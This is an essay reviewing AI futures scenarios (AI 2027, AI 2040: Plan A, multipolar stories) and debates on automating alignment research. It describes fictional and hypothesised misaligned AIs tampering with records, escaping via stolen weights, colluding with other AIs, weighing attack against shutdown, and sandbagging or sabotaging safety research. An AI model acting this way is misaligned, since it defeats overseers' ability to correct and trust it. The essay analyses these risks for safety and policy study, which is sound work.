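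Workers, managers and regulators adapt to AI in this scenario, and more and more jobs consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they did it. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in alignment as a safeguard. They prefer to give each system access only to what it needs, monitor it, and stop it automatically when something goes wrong. They expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI loses money. For example, the cautious Waymo leads in driverless cars, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed.

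In AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures show that AI spreads quickly, but they don't show people giving up control, since a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides on the treatment.

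Alexander argues more convincingly that the events of *AI 2027* require only AI companies, governments and armies to adopt AI quickly. AI companies use their own newest models straight away, and few regulations stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they think the risks come mostly from deploying AI rather than developing it. But in the scenario, Agent-4 is dangerous while it is still doing research inside OpenBrain, and that danger would be the same even if hospitals took 20 years to buy similar systems.

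The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real tasks at which an AI could greatly outperform humans who have AI tools. For example, they predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. He suggests that someone who had only met the people of one village would not have predicted that anyone could be as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

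If AI goes far beyond that level, he doubts that monitoring and restricted access can contain it. He borrows a computer security joke that a good password protects you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. He would rather make sure that Mossad doesn't want to kill you. But he agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable early on and might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak.

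Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. Two months later, in November 2025, the two teams published a joint piece in Asterisk magazine, which AI Futures Project lists as "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". Their separate essays already agreed that AI would become much more capable than it was in 2025, and that this would not happen in a single jump. Alexander adds that a smooth curve can still be very steep. He expects AI to start improving itself in a powerful feedback loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be futile to describe what comes after the world in their essay.

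### How fast AI has improved since then

The timeline in The Plateau has already proved wrong. The Centre for Future Generations stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025, and this one has progress nearly stalling by late 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and not by much.

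Todd's own forecasts were also too low, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype. In March 2025 he projected what AI could do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and AI has improved faster than that. He also expected the main sources of progress, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, to keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

Forecasters did better in a survey of predictions for 2025 alone. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. So some people could predict progress fairly well a year ahead, but their errors, like Todd's, were mostly underestimates.

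According to GO-Science, the 50 per cent time horizon of leading models on software tasks rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or

log₂(180) ≈ 7.5 doublings,

about one every three months. Software is among the easiest fields for AI to learn, so other work may be changing more slowly. But progress has not yet run into anything like the Plateau's wall, and the research group METR has estimated that AI's help with research is now speeding up progress at Anthropic.

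Progress could still slow later. Slow Burn has it slowing only after 2028, so nobody can say yet whether that scenario is wrong. The forecasts are also weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. Revenue is a fairer test of their view because it reflects how much people pay to use AI. GO-Science reports that revenues at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown severalfold year on year, and that ChatGPT went from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. This suggests adoption is fast, though customers can spend heavily on AI and still keep control of it.

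### Defence instead of a trustworthy leader

*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises *AI 2027* for greatly increasing the leading AI's powers while hardly improving everyone else's defences. In the scenario's race ending, AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029, but a year later people have no better protection against germs than they had in 2025. Buterin argues that if technology advances that fast, defenders should get some of the benefit.

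He begins with disease, because Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it to a third of that, and strengthening the immune system could divide it by another 1.5. Together these measures reduce the spread by a factor of

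4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, about as many as with measles. With all three measures, each would infect 15 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.8 others, and the outbreak would die out. But if an attacker designed the disease so that the sensors missed it, the factor would fall to 6, each person would infect 2.5 others, and the disease would spread. Buterin proposes continuously sequencing the genetic material in the environment so that an unknown virus sets off an alarm, and his defence against a quiet epidemic depends heavily on that alarm.

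Buterin wants these measures to create a high chance that any attack would at least partly fail, because an AI that already has a powerful position might then decide not to risk one. He still thinks a biological war would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't claim that people would win it. He admits that the measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

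Imperfect defences can deter an AI much more easily when it expects to do well without attacking. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI can achieve 80 per cent of its goals by leaving people alone, all of them if it attacks and wins, and none if it attacks and loses. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 80 per cent. If people are about to shut it down, so that it can expect to achieve only 5 per cent by waiting, any chance of winning above 5 per cent makes an attack worthwhile.

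Defences also have to survive hacking and propaganda. Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about hacking than most experts. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find plenty of bugs at first, but if everyone had such tools, programmers could find the bugs before releasing their software. He expects defenders to win eventually in the systems that keep people alive. He also argues that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI can't write secure code, people should reconsider how powerful superintelligence would be.

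He wants people to defend themselves against propaganda with personal AIs that run on their own devices and warn them about manipulation. Getting these AIs to everyone would take a long time, but protecting politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough for the few years that *AI 2027* covers. He also wants a less centralised internet, so that no single system can shape what everyone sees.

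Buterin adds a third condition, that local authorities control physical security and do not all answer to Consensus-1. The race ending does not meet this condition because the governments have handed their power to the same AI. Buterin's technologies would not help people if the attacker controlled their air filters, sensors and police. He presents local control as a choice that societies can still make, and he is probably right that it remains open in 2026. But somebody would have to make good decisions about defence years before the danger is obvious.

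The larger difficulty is finding an AI that can be trusted to build the defences. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps and filters in people's buildings. In *AI 2027*, though, the second-strongest AI is misaligned too. Strong defences would reduce the need for alignment but not remove it. The leading AI could be hostile, but other capable AIs would still have to be loyal to their users.

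Timing also matters. In Decentralised Mayhem, companies start selling advanced AI defences in mid-2028, months after the attacks begin. Buterin accepts that his arguments are stronger if AI takes longer to arrive. He noted in 2025 that the length of tasks AI could do alone was doubling about every seven months, which would let it do tasks as long as a human career in the mid-2030s. By February 2026 the length had reached 12 hours, between 12 and 13 doublings short of a career of 80,000 working hours. AI would reach career length around the middle of 2033 if each doubling took seven months, or in the spring of 2029 at the recent rate of three months.

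Buterin still favours slowing AI development, preferably through a treaty on advanced computer hardware, so he doesn't think defence makes coordination unnecessary. But he disagrees with people who want one well-meaning company or country to get far ahead, because he thinks defence becomes hopeless when nobody else can keep up with the leader.

### Several powerful AIs at once

Steven Veld's story for AI Futures Project keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but makes the race closer by giving OpenBrain two strong rivals. One of them, Elaris Labs, ends up with a mostly aligned AI called Elara-3. The American president orders Elara-3 and OpenBrain's Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human experts can only conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and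 the president has it shut down.

By then Agent-4 has helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It forms an alliance with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned, and later publishes itself on the internet. It tells dozens of governments that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it, and it gains control of some of their weapons. In December 2027 Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

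The two misaligned AIs now put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They expect America to pull ahead soon, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave the Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts and tells the White House everything. The three AIs then design Consensus-1 to enforce both the secret deal and a public arms control treaty.

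In later decades people settle other galaxies under an American-led world government, but three-quarters of space is permanently closed to them. This is a worse bargain for people than the one in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the aligned AI gets most of space. The two AIs would probably lose a war, but they get remarkably good terms because Elara-3 and the people it serves have much more to lose from fighting.

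The story relies on exceptional coordination more than *AI 2027* does. Its treaty binds America, China and other states, shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months, and bans AI research for most of 2028. The governments agree because the alternative may be a world war. Kokotajlo, commenting on the story, found the sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he had seen similar things happen in his team's exercises. Veld thinks the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out.

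Rivalry helps people in one clear way, since more developers means more chances for one of them to succeed at alignment. If three companies each have an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent.

But the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. A world with many developers will probably contain both aligned and misaligned AIs, so the outcome depends on which kind has the advantage.

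Veld thinks aligned AIs benefit from having the truth and most people on their side. Misaligned ones can break laws, lie and threaten without asking anyone's permission, and they gain a great deal where attack is easier than defence. In his story, companies also release powerful models earlier because they are competing for customers. This is dangerous, but it alerts the public and the government sooner. He admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

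Misaligned AIs might also hesitate to build more powerful ones. Gatlen, in a response to *AI 2027* on LessWrong, points out that Agent-4 faces its own alignment problem when it designs Agent-5, which could turn against it. It might therefore secretly work more slowly until it was sure of its successor, or warn people about Agent-5's faults. Gatlen gives a 21.3 per cent chance that Agent-4 would believe it had solved the problem within the month the story allows. If it didn't believe this, the chance that it would delay progress by at least three months is 58.2 per cent. Combining the two gives

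0.787 × 0.582 ≈ 46 per cent.

These numbers come from intuition, as Gatlen says. A delay would give researchers more time to notice a problem, without any government having to order a pause. But Agent-4 would spend the same months learning how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. If nobody caught it, people would face a hostile Agent-5 that was more reliably loyal to Agent-4. Competition from China could also force Agent-4 to go ahead before it was ready.

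Gatlen doubts that misaligned AIs could make deals like those in *AI 2027* either. The weaker AI couldn't check whether the stronger one was cheating in the design of their joint successor, and copying an AI's values into a new system might take years. In one of Gatlen's examples, a war would have a 40 per cent chance of leaving the stronger AI in control, a 10 per cent chance of leaving the weaker one in control and a 50 per cent chance of destroying both. Both would do better to draw lots, with an 80 per cent chance of winning for the stronger AI and 20 per cent for the weaker, and delete the loser, but nobody could make the loser comply.

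At first, Veld's AIs solve this problem by depending on each other, since neither could seize power alone. Later they rely on Consensus-1, though they are not entirely confident that they have built it correctly. If Gatlen is right, the AIs would find it much harder to form an alliance against humanity. They would also find it much harder to reach the peace that ends Veld's story, because it depends on them trusting a successor they designed together.

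## AI 2040: Plan A, the coordinated route the AI 2027 team recommends

In *AI 2027* and in Veld's follow-up, the great powers sign a treaty after their AIs have already become dangerous. The AI Futures Project would prefer that they sign one before then. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead describe how that could happen. The plan depends on exceptional coordination from the start.

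### What the two countries agree to

The story begins in much the same world as *AI 2027*. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American election, and the new president proposes joint regulation to China. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team's rule was to have Americans make only good decisions, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when that benefits them. China accepts because it also fears losing control of AI and prefers an enforced tie to losing the race.

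The two governments decide who may buy new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of chips. A secret project using the remainder would need more than a decade to become a serious threat.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described four principles:

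- Buy time. AI keeps improving every year, but nobody lets AI research speed itself up without limit.
- Open research. Companies publish how they train their models, though not the finished models, and customers' conversations stay private.
- Wide access. Other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group has much better AI than everybody else.
- Reversibility. If the deal breaks down, the two sides destroy the data centres they built while it lasted.

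To make the last of these possible, America puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its in Canada. Each country can then destroy the other's machines without attacking its territory, "bloodlessly", as *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts it. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a coded permission.

AI improves mainly because companies add more chips, while regulators hold back new algorithms. Even so, the economy grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33. In the mid-2030s both countries pause AI development at the level of top human experts. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and a public dividend supports the rest. Around 2040, people trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. The AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without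 the deal.

### Recommending a plan that will probably not happen

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happens, there is a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

Whether to recommend a plan at those odds depends on how much better things would go if people followed it. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. Suppose that risk is 55 per cent, and that publishing the plan raises its chance of adoption from 10 to 12 per cent. The overall risk then falls by

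0.02 × (55 − 15) = 0.8 percentage points,

which is a lot when everybody's life is at stake. But for someone who puts the risk without a deal at 15 per cent or less, Plan A has large costs and no benefit on this measure. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, takes the plan very seriously but agrees that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose it.

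The calculation also has to include deals that fail. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If Kokotajlo accepts that figure and his 15 per cent covers those cases, a failed deal can lead to catastrophe at most

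0.15 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 31 per cent

of the time. He would then have to believe that a deal which fails usually leaves the world safer than no deal at all, and some critics doubt this.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks societies should deal with AI as they have dealt with everything else, by trial and error, except for a few narrow risks such as engineered diseases. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that Plan A is the most plausible way for trial and error to work, because it would give people ten years to make and correct mistakes, while the alternatives would give them a few months at most.

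The team also sketches alternatives to Plan A. In Plan B, America sabotages rival projects to gain time. In Plan C, it uses its lead to work on safety, much as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending, and in Plan D it simply races. Kokotajlo considers all three worse than Plan A, though the team has said that Plan S, a complete shutdown, might be better. He recommends Plan A even though he expects that people will not solve the problems in time.

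### Compared with the slowdown ending

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about six months after the committee's vote. Plan A allows ten years, and the pause can continue until alignment is solved, since Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. Because DeepCent is close behind in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain returns to models whose reasoning people can't read. Under Plan A, nobody gains much by hurrying, so developers have less reason to give up readable reasoning.

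Plan A also spreads power more widely than the slowdown ending, which leaves a committee of 10 to 20 people in charge of the only aligned superintelligence. Under Plan A, companies in several countries sell equally capable AIs, and anyone can check how the companies trained them. America's share of the world's computing power falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, China's rises from 8 to 20, and everyone else's from 12 to 45.

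However, *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that governments could use the inspection equipment to read almost everything people ask an AI to do. Under the plan, some computers would keep no records of customers' requests, but these would be a tiny share of the total. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D. He added that Plan A would still work with far more private use and without its ban on powerful downloadable models.

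The treaty in the slowdown ending can hardly collapse, because an AI enforces it whatever later governments want. Under Plan A, governments have to keep the agreement going themselves for a decade, and a collapse becomes more dangerous every year. Tom Davidson works this out in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, which makes four tenfold increases. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI research about five times faster. By 2040 it would therefore be

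5⁴ = 625 times faster,

and a burst that would have lasted a year in 2030 would be over in about 14 hours.

The threat to destroy each other's data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that either country would carry it out. The fear of retaliation that keeps countries from starting a nuclear war would here keep them from punishing a cheat. If America cheated and China struck its data centres, America would strike back and both countries would lose their data centres. Each would be left with the chips it has in storage, roughly as many as it owned before the deal, so China would go from having more than half as much computing power as America to having a tenth. It would also have wrecked much of its own economy.

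Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs order the strike without asking anyone. This would remove the hesitation. But Friedman already worries that a false alarm could set off the destruction, and automation would leave less time to notice the mistake.

Davidson would prefer to start by halting production of new chips and improving AI slowly through better software. The AI 2027 team objects that nobody can unlearn an algorithm and that secret projects could steal it. They add that more chips let developers run large models that reason in words. Davidson accepts these points, but argues that it is easier to add chips later than to persuade people to destroy them. He is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but warns that its collapse could speed up AI development. Someone who thinks disaster is 99 per cent likely anyway would lose little from that, but someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent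 could lose a great deal.

### Dismantling chip production instead

In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter asked why countries with this much political will would not destroy most of their advanced chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. The commenter estimated that if the agreement then broke down, the countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and could use that time to negotiate another agreement.

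The commenter also thought governments would be much better at guarding physical objects than at controlling research. He imagined an American regulator whose 200 staff hear that an Indian model has become subtly cleverer. They are also handling complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time they act, several other companies have copied the Indian method.

Kokotajlo replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with perhaps 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of computers, might win outright in a world that had given them up. The commenter answered that hidden chips would wear out after about five years, and that spies would probably find the project and somebody would bomb it.

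Another participant offered some evidence that rebuilding would take a long time. China has been trying since about 2019 to build its own version of the most advanced chip-making machine. Even with former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, it was aiming for working chips only in 2028. But countries that had dismantled their own industry would probably still have more of the necessary knowledge than China had, unless they also managed to disperse the experts.

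*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades, but concedes that governments will not adopt it soon. Nate Soares, who also prefers a shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written. But he thinks attempting it could lead to a shutdown, because it might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders stop.

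### The intended reader

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum could not work out who the AI Futures Project's scenario was for. The reader thought that politicians neither know nor care about some of its concepts, and that much of it would seem too strange to people who work in ordinary politics. Toby Tremlett, who had started the discussion, guessed that politicians' staff would read it and that it would make the authors more likely to be asked for advice. He also thought the title was clever, because politicians may soon be looking for a comprehensive plan.

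Alexander gives a similar justification, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The team tried to make the main text less strange by moving its auctions of galaxies to an epilogue. But a busy official would still have trouble telling which events the team recommends and which it included for realism. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, made this criticism, and the team agrees that it could have separated the two better.

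### Political realism and the state of the talks

Friedman mainly objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who gets what. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If America kept its lead, China would see the deal as a way to hold it back. Inspections can reveal cheating but can't make either side want to stay in the deal. Friedman also thinks the plan assumes that America can command industry as China does, and that China will be as open to auditors as America is.

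*Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China may not think it needs rescuing. China was perhaps eight months behind in AI when the review appeared, but it leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. The review also criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. When the two countries disagree about a risky training method in the scenario, their presidents shout at each other until one gives way.

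Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said that America would then have more. He said the team had debated how much structure to impose on resolving disputes and would welcome a better proposal. He told Rodriguez that he pictures hundreds of Chinese and American officials in constant contact. His model is the wartime alliance in which America and the Soviet Union planned the war together even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate closely, but these two had a common enemy that was already attacking. Greenblatt's more modest defence is that even a partial or badly executed version would help, as long as it included verification and a great deal of openness.

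Actual diplomacy has been closer to the gradual approach Friedman favours, which begins with hotlines and narrow promises. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* recounts that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this with official talks about military AI, but noted that the two countries disagreed about the role of bodies like the United Nations.

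In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping arranged talks in Washington on AI governance. But by December the United States and China had not agreed to count each other's chips or inspect each other's data centres, both of which Plan A requires.

The scenario doesn't need a deal until about 2029, which leaves some time. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop, but Friedman reports that the project's own assessment found much of the core work behind schedule or not yet begun.

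## AI systems doing alignment research as the turning point

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that purely human research probably wouldn't solve alignment even in the ten years that Plan A allows. His hope depends on AI systems that are good enough to do the research and honest enough for people to believe the results.

In most of the optimistic scenarios, the turning point is alignment research done mostly by AI systems themselves. Dai's Research Assistant is built only for this work. Karnofsky's lucky company gets millions of person-years of safety work from copies of its first human-level system, and OpenBrain uses this research to progress from Safer-1 to Safer-4. The main exceptions are scenarios in which AI never becomes capable enough to need such research.

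Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that if fast AI labour drives capability research while safety research depends on slow, scarce humans, the humans will run out of time. His first target is an "alignment MVP" (from the software term "minimum viable product"), an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP too. That is a good reason to aim for an alignment MVP first, though it doesn't show that people can build one.

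### A version from inside an AI company

Sam Bowman led a technical safety group at Anthropic when he wrote *The Checklist* (2024), his view of what Anthropic or a similar company would have to do. He said that it didn't commit Anthropic to anything and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

Bowman divides the work into three chapters. In the first, before AI can replace people in remote jobs, the company keeps up with the leading developers and aligns its systems well enough to get useful research out of them. It also builds safeguards that should hold even if the systems try to cause harm. The alignment can be imperfect because nobody yet trusts these systems with the most dangerous decisions.

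In the second chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", systems about as good as human researchers work out how to align much stronger ones. By the end of it, the company must have "fully, perfectly solved" either alignment or something nearly as hard, such as corrigibility. The third chapter, about life with superhuman AI, contains no tasks. Bowman thinks that by then it would probably be too late to recover from a major error, and AI would do any remaining research better than people.

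Bowman warns in *The Checklist* that the second chapter could end abruptly if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. The company would therefore have to do its hardest work in a period whose length it doesn't control. One commenter complained that Bowman named no concrete research projects that might produce a perfect solution, and suspected that few existed. The commenter wanted perhaps five years or more between AI that matches the best human experts and AI that is wildly superhuman. People would use that time to build AIs whose judgement they could trust on questions they couldn't check themselves, and those AIs would help decide what to do next.

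The commenter's technical goal is more modest than Bowman's, but a company can't give itself five years when its rivals are a few months behind. The commenter's version therefore probably needs exceptional coordination, while Bowman's needs the alignment research to be finished very quickly.

### The argument as an induction

The optimistic argument works like a proof by induction. The base case is that people can build a roughly human-level system that is safe enough to use. The inductive step is that each aligned system can help people align a slightly stronger one. If both hold, people can reach superintelligence without ever having to align a system far more capable than they are in one attempt.

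In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute imagine a company developing a series of agents. People and many copies of Agent N study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the work each time.

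In mathematics the step is certain, but here it only has a probability. As with Magma's ten generations of AI, a probability of 0.95 at each handover leaves alignment about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. If the probability is 0.99, the chance is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. A small difference in reliability matters more as the series gets longer:

| Chance of surviving each handover | After 10 handovers | After 50 handovers |
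|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% |

All of these figures have to be multiplied by the chance that the first system was aligned. They also assume that a failed handover is permanent, which is the most pessimistic assumption. If 5 per cent of handovers go wrong but people catch and repair four out of five failures before the next handover, only 1 per cent do lasting damage, and the chance that alignment survives ten handovers rises from 60 to 90 per cent.

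Late repairs help too. Suppose nobody catches a failure at once, but at each later handover there is a 20 per cent chance of discovering the fault and putting it right. The chance that the current system is aligned then settles at

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 80 per cent,

however many handovers there are. (This counts only whether the latest system is aligned, and ignores any harm that a misaligned one did in the meantime.)

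To make such repairs, people need a way to check the new system that doesn't rely entirely on the old one, and they need to find the fault before it causes irreversible harm. It also matters whether the system resists. An AI with flawed values that still wants people to correct it may point out the flaw itself, while a schemer would try to pass its goals on unnoticed, as Agent-4 planned to do.

### Whether each step is small enough

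Two researchers argued about the inductive step on LessWrong in 2025. The optimist thought existing models were already aligned enough to serve as the base case. He argued that during most of its training, a new model is less capable than the finished model overseeing it, so developers can instil good values early and then preserve them. He added that developers can learn from failures, as engineers do when a bridge collapses.

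His opponent, who works at Anthropic, agreed that this was the main plan and gave it a reasonable chance. But he expected the gap between successive models to grow, because AI capability improves exponentially. He also thought that a misaligned model too weak to take over the world could sabotage safety research so that its successor shared its goals, and leave the takeover to that successor.

Another participant asked what units capability was being measured in. Models' scores across many benchmarks had risen by about the same amount each year, and the length of the tasks they could do had doubled at a steady rate, which one could equally describe as a constant gap. The Anthropic researcher replied that revenue from AI was growing exponentially, and that overseeing something cleverer than yourself may not break down into easier pieces. The answer depends on how often the older model would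 miss a fault in the newer one, which none of these figures measures.

The optimist's main evidence was an experiment in which people with little relevant knowledge used an AI assistant to answer difficult questions. The people and the assistant did better together than either did alone. But a researcher who had worked on a follow-up thought this was because each had skills the other lacked. Some questions were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and people had only five minutes, so they relied on the assistant to find the right passage. They then noticed when the passage didn't support the assistant's answer, since they were better readers than the models of 2022. A human working with a broadly superhuman AI may have nothing comparable to contribute.

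### Research with no quick test

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematical checks eventually expose most bad ideas. People can't use either method to test conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much of futurism, so they can only think and argue about it, and they often never agree.

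He thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary science that AI could do safely fairly soon. Deciding which threats matter, or whether a whole body of evidence shows that a system is safe, is more like philosophy. He would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers might leave some recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. A method that works there might also help people judge alignment research they can't fully follow.

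Knowing where a piece of work came from can also help people evaluate it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This is good evidence if the suspect is an ordinary person, who probably couldn't invent such a story, but no evidence if the suspect is a superintelligence. Similarly, people who knew that an AI was honestly trying to do good research could accept work that they would otherwise have to reject. But knowing this would require understanding the AI's motives, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

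Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones reviewers don't notice. Some will be unlike human errors. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. In other fields, later experiments or failures in use would expose such mistakes. In alignment, the first sign of an overconfident assessment might be a misaligned AI that the company has already deployed.

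They worry most about how people combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies, taken as independent, reduce the estimated chance that a model is scheming from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still one chance in ten that the theory is wrong and the studies show nothing, the true figure is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50 ≈ 5 per cent,

or about fifty times as high. Every study could be competent and honest, and the conclusion would still be dangerously wrong. Copies of one AI share their training and their blind spots, so they are more likely than a varied group of people to make this mistake.

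Carlsmith's plan is a sensible way to make progress on this, but researchers can test a method of judging research only on questions whose answers are already known. They still have to trust the method when they apply it to other questions.

### AI that holds back

A scheming AI could also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Carlsmith points out that this is separate from the problem of telling good research from bad. A company might reject every piece of sabotaged work and still never receive the idea that would have solved the problem. According to Anthropic, a company with such models would have to either distrust them and lose the help of its best tools, or trust them and risk not noticing the damage they do.

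Sabotage might need very little planning. The Anthropic researcher in the LessWrong exchange suggested that a model could flip a plus or minus sign in some of its experiments without writing down any suspicious reasoning. The best reply was that a company can repeat experiments and set up fake opportunities for sabotage. An AI trying to avoid all of these traps would have to think much harder, and would be more likely to give itself away.

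Carlsmith thinks the first AIs capable of alignment research may not be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and resemble the models of 2025, which he thought were very unlikely to be scheming. An AI can also help with one experiment without having any long-term goals. If the AIs are scheming, he would consider using them for work that people can check thoroughly, but only until that work produced a way to rule out scheming. He says this idea should scare us, and that a company in this position should first look for another plan.

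### What AI researchers have done so far

In 2025 AI systems already did some of the routine work in alignment research. Petri, an auditing tool released that year, simulates situations that might lead a model to misbehave. In 2026 researchers gave AI systems whole research problems to work on.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a small version of the problem of supervising something cleverer than yourself. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from these labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. For example, if the weak model were right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time with correct labels, a score of 0.23 would mean the strong model was right 64.6 per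 cent of the time, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4 per cent.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, then reached 0.97 in five days. The copies worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The result carried over unevenly to other settings. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, with the programming score still twice that of the humans. But when the team tried another of the leading methods on one of Anthropic's commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

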